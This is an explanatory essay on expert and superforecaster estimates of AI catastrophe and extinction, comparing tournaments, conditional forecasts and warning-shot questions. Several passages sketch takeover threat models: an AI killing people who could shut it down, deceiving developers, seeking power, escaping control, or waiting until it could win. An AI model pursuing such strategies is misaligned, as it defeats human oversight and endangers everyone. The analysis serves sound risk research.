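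An AI system that acted only in self-defence might kill everyone who could threaten it and ignore the rest, such as tribes in New Guinea, who can't shut down a data centre. Millions of people would survive, so this would be a catastrophe but not extinction.

But an AI could kill remote people without looking for them. Teams suggested that one might remove oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. Either change would reach the Sahara. Humans have likewise tolerated raccoons but driven many other animals to extinction by changing their habitats.

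This disagreement is partly about which kind of catastrophe is most likely. Suppose everyone agreed that a catastrophe caused by an AI acting against humanity had a 50 percent chance of ending in extinction, and that any other AI catastrophe, such as a terrorist's AI-designed epidemic, had a 1 percent chance. The groups' steps for 2050 could then come entirely from different mixtures:

superforecasters = (6 percent × 50 percent) + (94 percent × 1 percent) ≈ 4 percent

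AI experts = (43 percent × 50 percent) + (57 percent × 1 percent) ≈ 22 percent

In this example, the superforecasters think that one AI catastrophe in sixteen would involve a hostile AI, and the experts think that nearly half would. This explanation would fit the rise in the superforecasters' step after 2050, since they expected very advanced AI to arrive around 2060. The published medians aren't enough to tell whether this explanation is right or the groups really disagree about whether a hostile AI could go on to cause extinction. To find out, the XPT's organisers would have needed to ask for the chance of extinction separately for each cause.

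### Slower harm, according to the sceptics

An adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 explored these reasons further with 22 people. Rosenberg and colleagues put nine superforecasters and two domain experts in a sceptical group, and eleven domain experts in a worried group. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and other people in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried members. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work, and the median worried participant spent 31.

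During the project, the worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them cited growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4, a reason that had little to do with the sceptics' arguments.

As a check, the researchers also asked for the chance that more than 60 percent of humanity would die within five years at some point before 2100. The worried group's median was 32 percent and the sceptics' was 1 percent. Dividing the first set of forecasts by the second gives another rough step, from a disaster that kills most people to one from which humanity never recovers:

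worried group = 20 ÷ 32 = 63 percent

sceptics = 0.12 ÷ 1 = 12 percent

The gap here is as wide as in the XPT's forecasts for 2050, as one would expect from people chosen because they disagreed. The sceptics thought the deaths of most people were eight times as likely as a permanent catastrophe, so they must have expected survivors to rebuild in most cases.

The report names four sources of the dispute: when AI will far surpass humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing every person will remain difficult for them, and how well society will respond. The groups largely agreed that powerful AI was likely by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group 88 percent, that AI would by then outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields that depend on thinking. But some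 sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that people would still be needed for many tasks.

They also started from different precedents. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group reasoned from past extinctions, since the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, including large mammals on most continents.

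A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the worried group began its account of its own view by claiming that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics left this out when they described the same view. That claim reverses the reasoning in the germ example, where disaster requires every stage to succeed. If survival depended on five independent safeguards that each had a 90 percent chance of working, the chance of all five working would be only 59 percent. The estimated risk will therefore be low if forecasters count the obstacles to disaster and high if they count the obstacles to safety, and the two groups disagree about which to count.

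Another reader thought the worried group had to rely on long arguments, because nothing like an AI extinction has happened and the sceptics could point to the historical record. A third replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the worried group's failure to convince people with good forecasting records was a strong sign against its argument.

The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, not far below the worried group's 40 percent. Severe harm covered extinction, a misaligned AI halving the population, and a fall in average self-reported wellbeing to below 4 out of 10. If the sceptics' 30 percent were spread evenly over the thousand years, only about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100.

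The two groups differ in the same way on when humans might lose control to AI. Participants gave the year by which they expected to agree that AI had replaced humans as the main force deciding the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Not everyone would consider this a disaster, but someone who expects it in 2450 has little reason to expect AI to wipe out humanity this century.

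Several sceptics also said their low forecasts did not mean they were unconcerned. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying as to a 25 percent chance, since both were far too high.

### Objections to the definition of catastrophe

Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" that begins before 2100. A collapse means that the world economy stays below a trillion dollars a year, or the population below a million, continuously for at least a million years. A population that fell to 500,000 and recovered after 100,000 years would not count.

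One critic of the report estimated that this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover. He thought the economy would probably grow enormously under AI control and that the systems in power would keep some people alive. In one of his examples, AI systems seize power by force and kill billions, then leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources, enough to support a large population. In another, AI systems gain legal rights and peacefully acquire most of the world's wealth without killing anyone. He acknowledged that people might disagree about whether the peaceful outcome was bad.

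The researchers replied that they had wanted a broader definition, closer to Ord's destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but after several interviews with experts they could not find a satisfactory way to decide whether that had happened. Their advisers who were worried about AI thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger. The researchers agreed that a better question would have to measure AI's control of resources and power, and the Forecasting Research Institute's summary lists an improved definition of AI takeover as something to work on.

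The same objection applies to the XPT and LEAP, which measure large disasters by deaths. As the XPT's sceptics argued, people in the Sahara could survive a takeover, but they might still have no say in what happened afterwards. A forecaster who expected that outcome would give a low chance to extinction, and possibly to catastrophe, and would look like a sceptic in the medians.

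## Can these forecasts tell us whether a smaller disaster would come first?

The median AI expert in the XPT thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 four times as likely as AI extinction, and the median superforecaster thought it more than five times as likely. It is tempting to conclude that a catastrophe would probably come first and give people a chance to learn from it. The inference starts by subtracting the extinction forecast from the catastrophe forecast, which leaves the chance of a catastrophe that humanity survives:

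AI experts = 12 − 3 = 9 points, and 9 ÷ 12 = 75 percent

superforecasters = 2.13 − 0.38 = 1.75 points, and 1.75 ÷ 2.13 = 82 percent

Subtracting the median forecast for extinction from the median for catastrophe suggests that humanity survives in about three quarters of the AI experts' catastrophe scenarios and about four fifths of the superforecasters'. These rough figures are no evidence about what happens before an extinction, because the subtraction removes the scenarios in which extinction happens.

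### Two worlds with the same forecasts

Imagine two worlds called Staircase and Cliff. In Staircase, every extinction follows an earlier, separate AI catastrophe that people survived. In Cliff, extinction is always the first AI catastrophe. Out of a hundred possible futures, each world has:

| Futures out of 100, by 2100 | Staircase | Cliff |
|---|---|---|
| No AI catastrophe | 88 | 88 |
| AI catastrophe, and humanity survives | 9 | 9 |
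| Extinction after an earlier, separate catastrophe | 3 | 0 |
| Extinction with no earlier catastrophe | 0 | 3 |
| Correct forecast of AI catastrophe | 12% | 12% |
| Correct forecast of AI extinction | 3% | 3% |

A perfect forecaster would give the same two numbers in both worlds, even though the chance that a catastrophe comes before extinction is 100 percent in Staircase and zero in Cliff. The forecasts of 12 and 3 percent are therefore consistent with any chance from zero to 100 percent. The superforecasters' figures have the same problem, since their entire 0.38 percent chance of extinction could come from futures like the one in Cliff.

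The two worlds do differ in how much danger remains after people survive a first catastrophe. In Staircase, 12 futures contain such a moment and three of them end in extinction, so the chance of extinction has jumped from 3 to 25 percent. In Cliff, it has dropped to zero. If a share *s* of extinctions follow an earlier catastrophe, then:

chance of extinction after a survived catastrophe = 3*s* ÷ (9 + 3*s*)

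If half of extinctions followed a smaller catastrophe, the chance of extinction after surviving one would be 1.5 ÷ 10.5, or 14 percent. A forecaster's estimate of that chance would therefore also show how often they expect a smaller catastrophe to come before extinction.

Both worlds are conceivable. A capable AI system that expected people to shut it down after a failed attack would have a reason to wait until it could win, which could lead to Cliff. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes something closer to Staircase. In his model, AI leads to a series of harms, such as disinformation and growing concentration of wealth and power, that worsen one another until together they cause or amount to a catastrophe. The smaller harms always come first, but they might never kill fifty people in a single event, so a panel asked about harm events could miss them.

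### What the gap contains

The XPT's definitions make the gap harder to interpret. An extinction within five years also counts as a catastrophe, so the AI experts' 12 percent for catastrophe includes their 3 percent for extinction, even if all the deaths happen in one week. In a slower extinction, a tenth of humanity would have died while most people were still alive, but by then the disaster would be under way and it would be too late to warn them.

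The nine futures in which humanity survives may not contain many precursors either. Suppose an AI system releases a germ meant to kill everyone, a billion people die, and armies then destroy the computers it runs on. That catastrophe would be a failed attempt at extinction. With the system gone, it would serve as a warning only about later systems, if people went on to build them. Other catastrophes that humanity survives might not involve a hostile AI. A terrorist group's AI-designed epidemic would teach people a great deal about controlling access to pathogens, but less about keeping control of AI.

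The end date also complicates the answer, because a catastrophe in 2098 would count in the forecasts for 2100 as one that humanity survived, even if an AI killed the survivors in 2103.

### Would 800 million deaths be a warning?

Even if a catastrophe came before extinction, it would be a terrible way to learn about the danger. An AI catastrophe, by definition, kills over 800 million people, roughly ten times the death toll of the Second World War. The dead would include many of the people needed to write new rules, make vaccines and keep the power on. If the AI responsible was still running, the survivors would have to fight it before they could regulate AI.

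A disaster that large would be impossible to ignore, whereas people can explain away fifty deaths as one company's carelessness. The most useful warning would probably be large enough to change policy but small enough to leave governments working, which covers a wide range of sizes between LEAP's two thresholds.

LEAP's harm event is much closer to that range than an AI catastrophe is. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of a harm event by 2050. For a catastrophe by then, the median was 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly. But those numbers would still fit both a world where every catastrophe follows a harm event and a world where none does.

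The difference is that harm events are common enough in these forecasts for some to come first by luck. Suppose they happen at random and have no connection with catastrophes. The experts' 62 percent implies a yearly chance of 3.9 percent. If a catastrophe began in mid-2038, halfway between the survey and the end of 2050, the chance of at least one harm event in the twelve years before it would be:

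1 − 0.961¹² = 38 percent

The superforecasters' 70 percent implies about 4.8 percent a year, which gives 44 percent. For a catastrophe in mid-2030, only four years after the survey, the experts' rate gives just 15 percent. An early catastrophe leaves little time for a chance warning, and LEAP's experts thought an early catastrophe much more likely if AI progresses rapidly. (Harm events would presumably come faster in that case too, which would partly make up for the shorter time.)

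Those percentages would be higher if harm events and catastrophes had a common cause, such as companies releasing systems they don't understand. They would be lower if harm events served as warnings that led people to prevent catastrophes. Suppose that ten futures are heading for a catastrophe, a harm event comes first in five of them, and people respond well enough to prevent four of those five catastrophes. Six catastrophes still happen, only one of them after a warning. Half of the ten futures had a warning, but someone who looked only at the catastrophes that happened might conclude that warnings are rare.

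To judge whether smaller disasters make people safer, a forecaster has to compare the danger after a smaller disaster with the danger without one. Even a good estimate of how often a smaller disaster comes before the worst one would not be enough.

### How much would a smaller incident change the forecasts?

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, came closest to asking for that comparison. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each and asked which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and used one-minute estimates to choose which to study. For each of those, respondents estimated the chance of the event and the chance of extinction if it happened.

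Eight superforecasters answered, all sceptics from the adversarial collaboration, and on average they gave AI extinction a 0.25 percent chance. Eleven worried experts, who averaged 16.8 percent, each answered a random selection of the questions, so only four to six of them rated any one question. The multiplier in the table is each respondent's estimated chance of extinction if the incident happens, divided by their original estimate, then averaged over the group.

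| Incident | By | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: multiplier | Experts: chance | Experts: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 13.4 | 37% | 1.9 |
| A leading company's AI turns out to have deceived people | 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 |
| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI that sought power | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
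| AI kills over a million people, and the world responds poorly | 2050 | 6% | 23.2 | not asked | not asked |

Some rows have labels that sound more dramatic than their exact definitions. The lockout would count if AI systems in one country froze the assets of 1 percent of the population for a year, or kept 5 percent of voting-age citizens from a national election. The deception question could be satisfied by 10,000 dollars of damage and a panel's finding that the system had hidden its plan. The power-seeking question covered systems that cost at least 5 million dollars to develop and did something like hack a computer, take over a bank account or copy themselves.

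The million-death question is the only one in the table about a disaster on that scale. To count, the deaths had to be unintended by any human in charge of the AI, and a panel of experts had to find that the world's response had cut the chance of a similar incident in the next three years by less than 10 percent. The second condition limits the question to disasters that lead to little reduction in risk. It also rules out extinction, because the panel's members must survive to make the finding.

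Among the superforecasters, the 23-fold increase came mostly from one person. If the other six who answered had left their estimates unchanged, the seventh must have multiplied theirs by about 150. The lockout figure also came mostly from one superforecaster. McCaslin and colleagues report that this person raised their estimate a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 percent, while the other seven on average didn't move. Three of those seven made no change, and one became less worried.

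When one person in a group of eight is alarmed and the other seven are not, the group has no typical view for an average to describe. McCaslin and colleagues still defend using an average, because an outlier in a tiny sample may represent a real faction in the wider population. But this outlier's estimates were inconsistent. On a scale where 100 percent means that the answer would settle the extinction question, their one-minute estimates put the lockout question at 1.8 percent, and their slower estimates two months later put it at 25 percent. The group's rating of the million-death question was steadier, at 6.8 percent of the maximum in the quick round and 6.3 percent in the slow one, although a single person accounted for most of it both times.

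### From multipliers to warnings

The multipliers can be turned into the number that separates Staircase from Cliff. The superforecaster who was alarmed by a lockout gave it a 0.5 percent chance. Out of 100,000 futures, 500 would have a lockout, and 10 percent of those, or 50, would end in extinction. The same person expected 100 extinctions in all, since their original estimate was 0.1 percent. So half of the extinctions would follow a lockout. In general:

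share of extinction futures that contain the incident = chance of the incident × multiplier

0.5 percent × 100 = 50 percent

Even the person most impressed by this warning therefore expected half of all extinctions to come without it.

Applying the same formula to the superforecasters' averages for the million-death disaster gives an impossible result of 138 percent (6 percent times 23). The high multiplier came from one person and the typical probability from others, so their product doesn't match any respondent's forecast. The calculation has to be done for each respondent before averaging.

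With that caution, the experts' answers about power-seeking give a believable result. They put the chance of such an incident by 2050 at 54 percent and would multiply their extinction estimate by 1.4 if one happened, which implies that about 76 percent of their extinction futures would contain one. McCaslin and colleagues report that the experts would multiply the estimate by 0.6 if no such incident happened by 2050, so the 46 percent of futures without one would account for about 28 percent of the extinctions. The two shares add up to 104 percent, close enough to 100 to suggest that the averages are not badly misleading here.

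These experts seem to expect that most extinctions would come with at least one visible incident of an AI trying to seize power. However, there were only five of them, and an attempt to shut the system down counts even if it fails. Developers trying to switch off an AI on the first day of a takeover would therefore count, even though it would be too late for a warning.

A follow-up with seven of the superforecasters avoids the problem with averages. McCaslin and colleagues combined four events: the lockout, the shutdown of a power-seeking AI, the million-death disaster with a poor response, and a finding by experts that small groups will probably be able to make germs capable of causing extinction. Each event either happens or doesn't, which gives sixteen combinations. Each respondent gave every combination a probability, with the total adding up to 100 percent, and estimated the chance of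 extinction in each. They could also see the overall chance of extinction that their answers implied.

By then, the average estimate of extinction had risen to 0.94 percent, mainly because two people had become about four times as worried as before. The group gave a 2.82 percent chance to futures with both the million-death disaster and the finding about germs. In those futures, it put the chance of extinction at 6.21 percent:

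2.82 percent × 6.21 percent = 0.175 percent

0.175 ÷ 0.94 = 19 percent

So about a fifth of the extinction risk that these superforecasters saw comes from the 3 percent of futures where AI has killed a million people, the world has failed to respond and deadly germs are within reach. Futures with the same disaster but without the germs would add something to that fifth. The rest comes from futures with no such disaster by 2050, or with one that led to a better response.

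The group's estimate of the probability of extinction would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10 percent, if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high, or about 0.3 percent, if none did. These superforecasters would therefore see decades without incidents as reducing the danger but not removing it. In a pure Staircase world, decades without incidents would remove the danger almost entirely, at least until the next incident.

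A warning can make people safer even when the multiplier is large. A house is more likely to burn down if its smoke alarm is going off, because alarms usually go off when there is smoke, but having the alarm still makes the house safer. Likewise, a million deaths caused by AI would show that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, but might also lead them to take action that saves lives.

### Attribution, time and a response

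A smaller disaster works as a warning shot only if it comes before the larger one, people know that AI caused it, and they have time to act and then do something that helps.

Forecasting questions classify disasters by their actual cause. The XPT counted a disaster as due to AI if AI was its direct or proximate cause, which included events that would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement during the year before. A forecaster could count an AI-designed epidemic even if the public never learned where the germ came from. Scientists still disagree about how Covid-19 began, so it might take years to establish that AI had designed a new disease, and people might build several more generations of AI systems in the meantime.

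The time between two disasters is harder to judge from forecasts, because a question with a date of 2050 or 2100 doesn't specify an interval. A million-death disaster in March and an extinction in May would fit Staircase. Two of the 75 questions that McCaslin and colleagues wrote do include an interval. One describes an event in which AI kills at least 200 people or does $2 billion of damage, followed by another at least two years later. The other describes a large company whose use of AI kills at least 1,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, followed by a similar event within five years. Neither was in the main survey, so only one-minute estimates exist for them.

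Both questions came from interviews in which an expert imagined small disasters that nobody learned from. The expert behind the 200-death question described costly deception by misaligned AI at a time when there were no good ideas about what to do and little political interest in the problem. Other interviewees described "security theater" after a lockout, or a weak policy response to lethal accidents. The interviewers usually asked for a path of increasingly strong signs of danger, at three dates before 2100, so even someone who thought extinction would most likely come without any sign would have had to name some. The interviews are therefore not good evidence that experts expect warnings to come first and be ignored.

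One interviewee was more hopeful and described a major AI disaster that leads the US, China and other countries to cooperate closely on alignment. When the researchers turned this into a question that a judge could settle, they left out the disaster. The final question is only whether, by 2050, an international organisation will be setting standards for AI, with a budget of at least 20 million dollars, the US and China among its members, and leaders who understand the risk. A forecaster could give that a high probability without expecting any disaster, so the forecasts don't show how likely forecasters think it is that a disaster would lead to cooperation.

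Some of LEAP's panellists expected a warning to lead to protective rules in time to prevent a catastrophe, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Their forecasts already assume that a smaller disaster comes first and that governments respond well, so using them as evidence that a warning will come would be circular. The institute's summary doesn't give the number who reasoned this way, and others disagreed about how likely a disaster was to reach that size.

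Typical panellists seem to expect a government to block or limit an AI release well before AI kills fifty people in one event. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would block or limit an AI system's public launch over safety concerns by 2030. For 2034, the experts' median was 75 percent. The panel's forecasts imply only about a 16 percent chance of a harm event by the end of 2031 and 31 percent by the end of 2035.

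Forecasters who expected early restrictions cited a different kind of warning, Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI had become dangerously capable. They also cited powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Others thought that companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action, or that governments would regulate how people use AI rather than its release. A ban on public release is also a limited response, because the company could keep using the model internally, and the model could escape human control there.

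### Questions that would separate the two worlds

A survey could settle much of this by asking about the order of events directly. It would first need to define a warning event, for example as follows:

- AI causes an event that kills at least 10,000 people within a year.
- A scientific panel, chosen before the event, attributes it to AI within a year.
- At least two years pass before any larger AI disaster begins.

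Each respondent would then answer these questions:

1. What is the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100?
2. Suppose that AI does cause human extinction by 2100. What is the chance that at least one warning event came first?
3. What is the chance of at least one warning event by 2100, whether or not extinction follows?
4. Suppose that at least one warning event happens by 2100. What is the chance that AI causes human extinction by then?
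5. Suppose that a warning event happens. What is the chance that, within two years, the US, China and the EU all put binding limits on the kind of AI that caused it?
6. Suppose that a warning event happens. What is the chance of AI extinction by 2100 if they impose those limits, and if they don't?

The second question separates the two worlds, because someone who believed in Staircase would answer 100 percent and someone who believed in Cliff would answer zero. The fourth checks it. Take an invented respondent who gives extinction 3 percent, a warning before extinction 40 percent, and a warning event of any kind 30 percent. To be consistent, their answer to the fourth question must be:

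3 percent × 40 percent ÷ 30 percent = 4 percent

A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of a smaller disaster and a 3 percent chance of extinction overall can't consistently give a 15 percent chance of extinction after one. That would imply a 4.5 percent chance of extinction by that route (30 percent of 15 percent), which is more than the overall 3 percent.

The last two questions concern the response to a warning event. Suppose the respondent thinks binding limits are as likely as not after such an event, and gives extinction a 1 percent chance with them and a 7 percent chance without them. The average is 4 percent, which matches the respondent's estimate of the risk after a warning event. For this person, the event raises the risk from 3 to 4 percent, but binding limits would then cut it to 1 percent. Some of the difference between 1 and 7 percent might reflect the kind of world that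 passes such limits rather than the limits themselves, and no wording of the question can fully remove that problem.

Repeating the questions with thresholds of fifty deaths and a million deaths would let respondents show which size of warning they think would work. Respondents should also treat a hostile AI separately from human misuse, because a warning about one may be little help against the other. For events that do damage without killing many people, the survey could convert between deaths and damage at a fixed rate. *probability of ai caused disaster* quotes a Manifold question that counts each death as $10 million of damage.

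Answering these questions would be hard work for respondents. McCaslin and colleagues found that their superforecasters often struggled at first to give conditional forecasts that were consistent with their other answers, so the survey software checked each forecast and asked for a revision if it was inconsistent. The experts were much keener to suggest questions than to rate them. A panel such as LEAP could spread the questions over several waves and ask each person about only one size of warning event. Because the panel keeps individual answers, the institute could calculate the share of extinctions that each respondent expects to follow a warning, and publish the median.

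## How far can the numbers be trusted?

Better questions will help only if the people answering them can forecast accurately. The most direct evidence of whether they can comes from the XPT. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those outcomes with the predictions made in 2022. The 38 questions covered AI benchmarks, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, but none concerned an AI disaster. The results are therefore better evidence of the forecasters' general accuracy than of the accuracy of their disaster forecasts.

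### The forecasts that have come due

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
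| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each result, and multiplying the four ratios, gives a measure of how strongly the results favour the experts' view of AI:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

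The four results all came from the same rapid improvement in language models, and anyone who didn't foresee it would probably have been wrong on all four. If they count as one surprise, the evidence favours the experts by something nearer 3 to 1, compared with 65 to 1 if the results had been independent.

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air collected 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

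The groups of participants were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

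Scoring worse than the "no change" rule means little when the forecasts are about disasters. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a disaster a 1 percent chance and it doesn't happen, the forecaster scores 0.0001 and the rule, which gives it no chance, scores 0. If it does happen, the forecaster scores 0.98 and the rule scores 1. The rule therefore scores slightly better in every year without a disaster, even though it is a poor basis for disaster planning.

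### Does accuracy favour the worried or the sceptical?

The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose forecasts for 2100 deserve more weight. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

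This rules out a strong link but not a weak one. With 169 participants, correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction could arise by chance. Thirty-eight questions also give a noisy measure of skill, which makes any real correlation look smaller.

The result weakens one reason for preferring the lower estimates, which is that they came from the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts. The 2025 check provides no evidence that people who forecast the 2020s well are more likely to be right about 2100, and reciprocal scoring may have rewarded conformity instead of skill.

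The check also provides early evidence on whether superforecasters' skill carries over to technical subjects. They matched the specialists overall despite answering outside their own fields, but they did clearly worse on the four AI results, which are the most relevant here.

The check covers less than three years. Karger and colleagues wanted a new kind of tournament that would hold people accountable for short-term accuracy while finding ways to advance long-term debates. The first part has worked, but such a short record can't show whether anyone can forecast 78 years ahead.

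The disagreement between experts and superforecasters sets a minimum for the error in their forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to reach good predictions, but in most categories the two groups did not converge. The median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12 percent among experts and 2.13 percent among superforecasters. The midpoint between those figures in ratio terms is about 5 percent, so whatever the best estimate is, at least one group must be off by a factor of about 2.4 or more.

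### Numbers without a tested method

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued October 2026) that governments should not rely on such figures at all. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, by counting past cases, deriving the number from a trusted model, or offering a personal judgement.

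Estimating a probability by counting past events requires a reference class, a set of events similar enough to the one being forecast. Car insurers have a good one, and their estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20 percent depending on the data they choose. Finding one is harder for geopolitical events. Greece leaving the euro, Philip Tetlock's example, could be grouped with failed negotiations or with withdrawals from treaties. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

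Models do no better, they argue, because nobody has a theory of AI from which to calculate the danger. The risk from asteroids, by contrast, can be calculated because their motion follows known physics. The XPT's results fit this part of the argument, because the two groups gave almost the same figure for natural causes, including asteroids, and very different figures for AI.

They argue, partly on democratic grounds, that a government that restricts the open release of AI models owes the people and companies it burdens a reason they could accept. A forecast of 5 percent is not such a reason if nobody can explain how the forecasters arrived at it. Readers also tend to give a number more credit than the same opinion in words, because most published probabilities come from some established method.

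This objection is about extinction, and it is weaker for smaller disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor say that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable. Harm events have passable reference classes, such as software faults in aircraft, cyberattacks on hospitals and industrial accidents. None is exact, since the question is how often AI will be the cause, but a forecaster can at least ask how often accidents kill fifty people and what share of the machinery AI will soon run. An AI catastrophe is much more like extinction in this respect, because no technology has ever killed a tenth of humanity.

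Karger argues for stating numbers because people who don't state one are usually relying on one anyway. Rodriguez, who interviewed him with Harris, pointed out that a person who calls the risk "high" might mean 2, 40 or 80 percent. A law that makes sense at 40 percent could be wasteful at 2, and two officials who both say "high" may never find out that they disagree.

Karger also concedes much of the objection. He thinks there is less evidence so far that forecasts from online volunteers, or even from experts, are useful to governments. He mentioned research by Michael Horowitz and co-authors on US intelligence agencies, which tried accurate prediction systems of this kind but did not build them into their reports. Bureaucracy and poor incentives were partly to blame, but decision-makers were also not ready to accept a number without an explanation. He contrasted this with a retail sales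 index he helps produce at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, where his colleagues can see how the data lead to the figure.

The written explanations in the XPT and LEAP let a policymaker judge whether the reasons for worry are good. But they seldom show why those reasons lead to a forecast of 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing.

### Careless answers, dropouts and outside reviews

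Some critics of the XPT say participants did not engage seriously with the questions or with one another. The time participants spent is some evidence against this. Clancy (2023), who used the tournament's forecasts in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, noted that respondents typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, though he added that this doesn't make the forecasts correct. The 2025 check is stronger evidence, because people answering at random would not have beaten the educated public by such a margin.

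Using medians also limits the effect of careless answers. Suppose 80 people answer carefully, all below 50 percent, and 20 others type 50 without thinking. The careless answers contribute 10 points to the mean, but they only move the median from about the 40th-lowest careful answer to about the 50th-lowest. The institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. There was weak evidence that it beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

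The median gives less protection against careless answers when probabilities are very small. Answers about extinction differ by factors of thousands, so moving ten places up the ranking can multiply the figure several times. Careless answers also tend to be too high, because there is far more room to err above 0.01 percent than below it. And a median can't correct a mistake that most people share, such as underestimating AI progress.

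The Unjournal, an organisation that arranges public reviews of research, published two anonymous evaluations of the XPT report in the summer of 2024: *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks*. The main criticisms were:

- Participants received no training in forecasting rare events, and the organisers might have found better ways to ask about them.
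- Showing participants a list of earlier estimates may have anchored their answers.
- The organisers may not have allowed enough for bias from dropouts.
- The confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, partly because the organisers did not estimate how far participants' answers depended on one another.

The last of these can make a large difference. The organisers calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the answers many times and seeing how much the median moves. The usual version treats every answer as independent, but teammates had been reading one another's arguments for months. Suppose that teams had 12 members and that teammates' answers had a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure). The 39 experts who finished the tournament would then carry as much information as:

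39 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.3) ≈ 9 independent people

The true interval would be about twice as wide as the published one.

The Unjournal later asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to compare the 2023 report with the 2025 journal article. Nobody has verified the resulting comparison, *Deep Analysis*, so it is weak evidence, but some of its figures are easy to check. It lists 72 superforecasters and 39 experts who completed all four stages. Since 89 superforecasters and 80 experts were recruited, 19 percent of the superforecasters and 51 percent of the experts dropped out, the same rates a reader gave in a comment on the institute's announcement. According to *Deep Analysis*, the article added a statement about access to the data but no new statistical analysis, and it discussed dropouts less than the report did.

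The comparison also quotes a new passage in which the organisers say they may have been wrong to let participants drop their anonymity after the first stage, because people change their minds more easily when they haven't committed themselves in public. If so, participants failed to converge partly out of pride, and the final medians stayed closer to the participants' first guesses than the arguments justified.

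### What does 0.01 percent mean?

The most serious doubt about the small numbers comes from the institute's experiment on members of the public. Their median forecast of extinction caused by AI fell from 2 percent to one in 30 million after they saw a list of rare events.

The second version of the question gave examples and expressed probabilities as "one in so many" instead of percentages, and either change could have caused the drop. People mostly see percentages between 5 and 95, as in election forecasts, and mostly see odds in connection with lotteries and lightning. Someone who believes that extinction is possible but very unlikely might therefore write "1 percent" in one format and "one in a million" in the other, and mean the same thing. If this explains the drop, the examples hardly mattered.

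An experiment with four groups would separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the events shown. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds. In each pair, one group would see rare events and the other would see common ones, such as a coin landing tails. If the two odds groups gave similar low answers, the format would be responsible.

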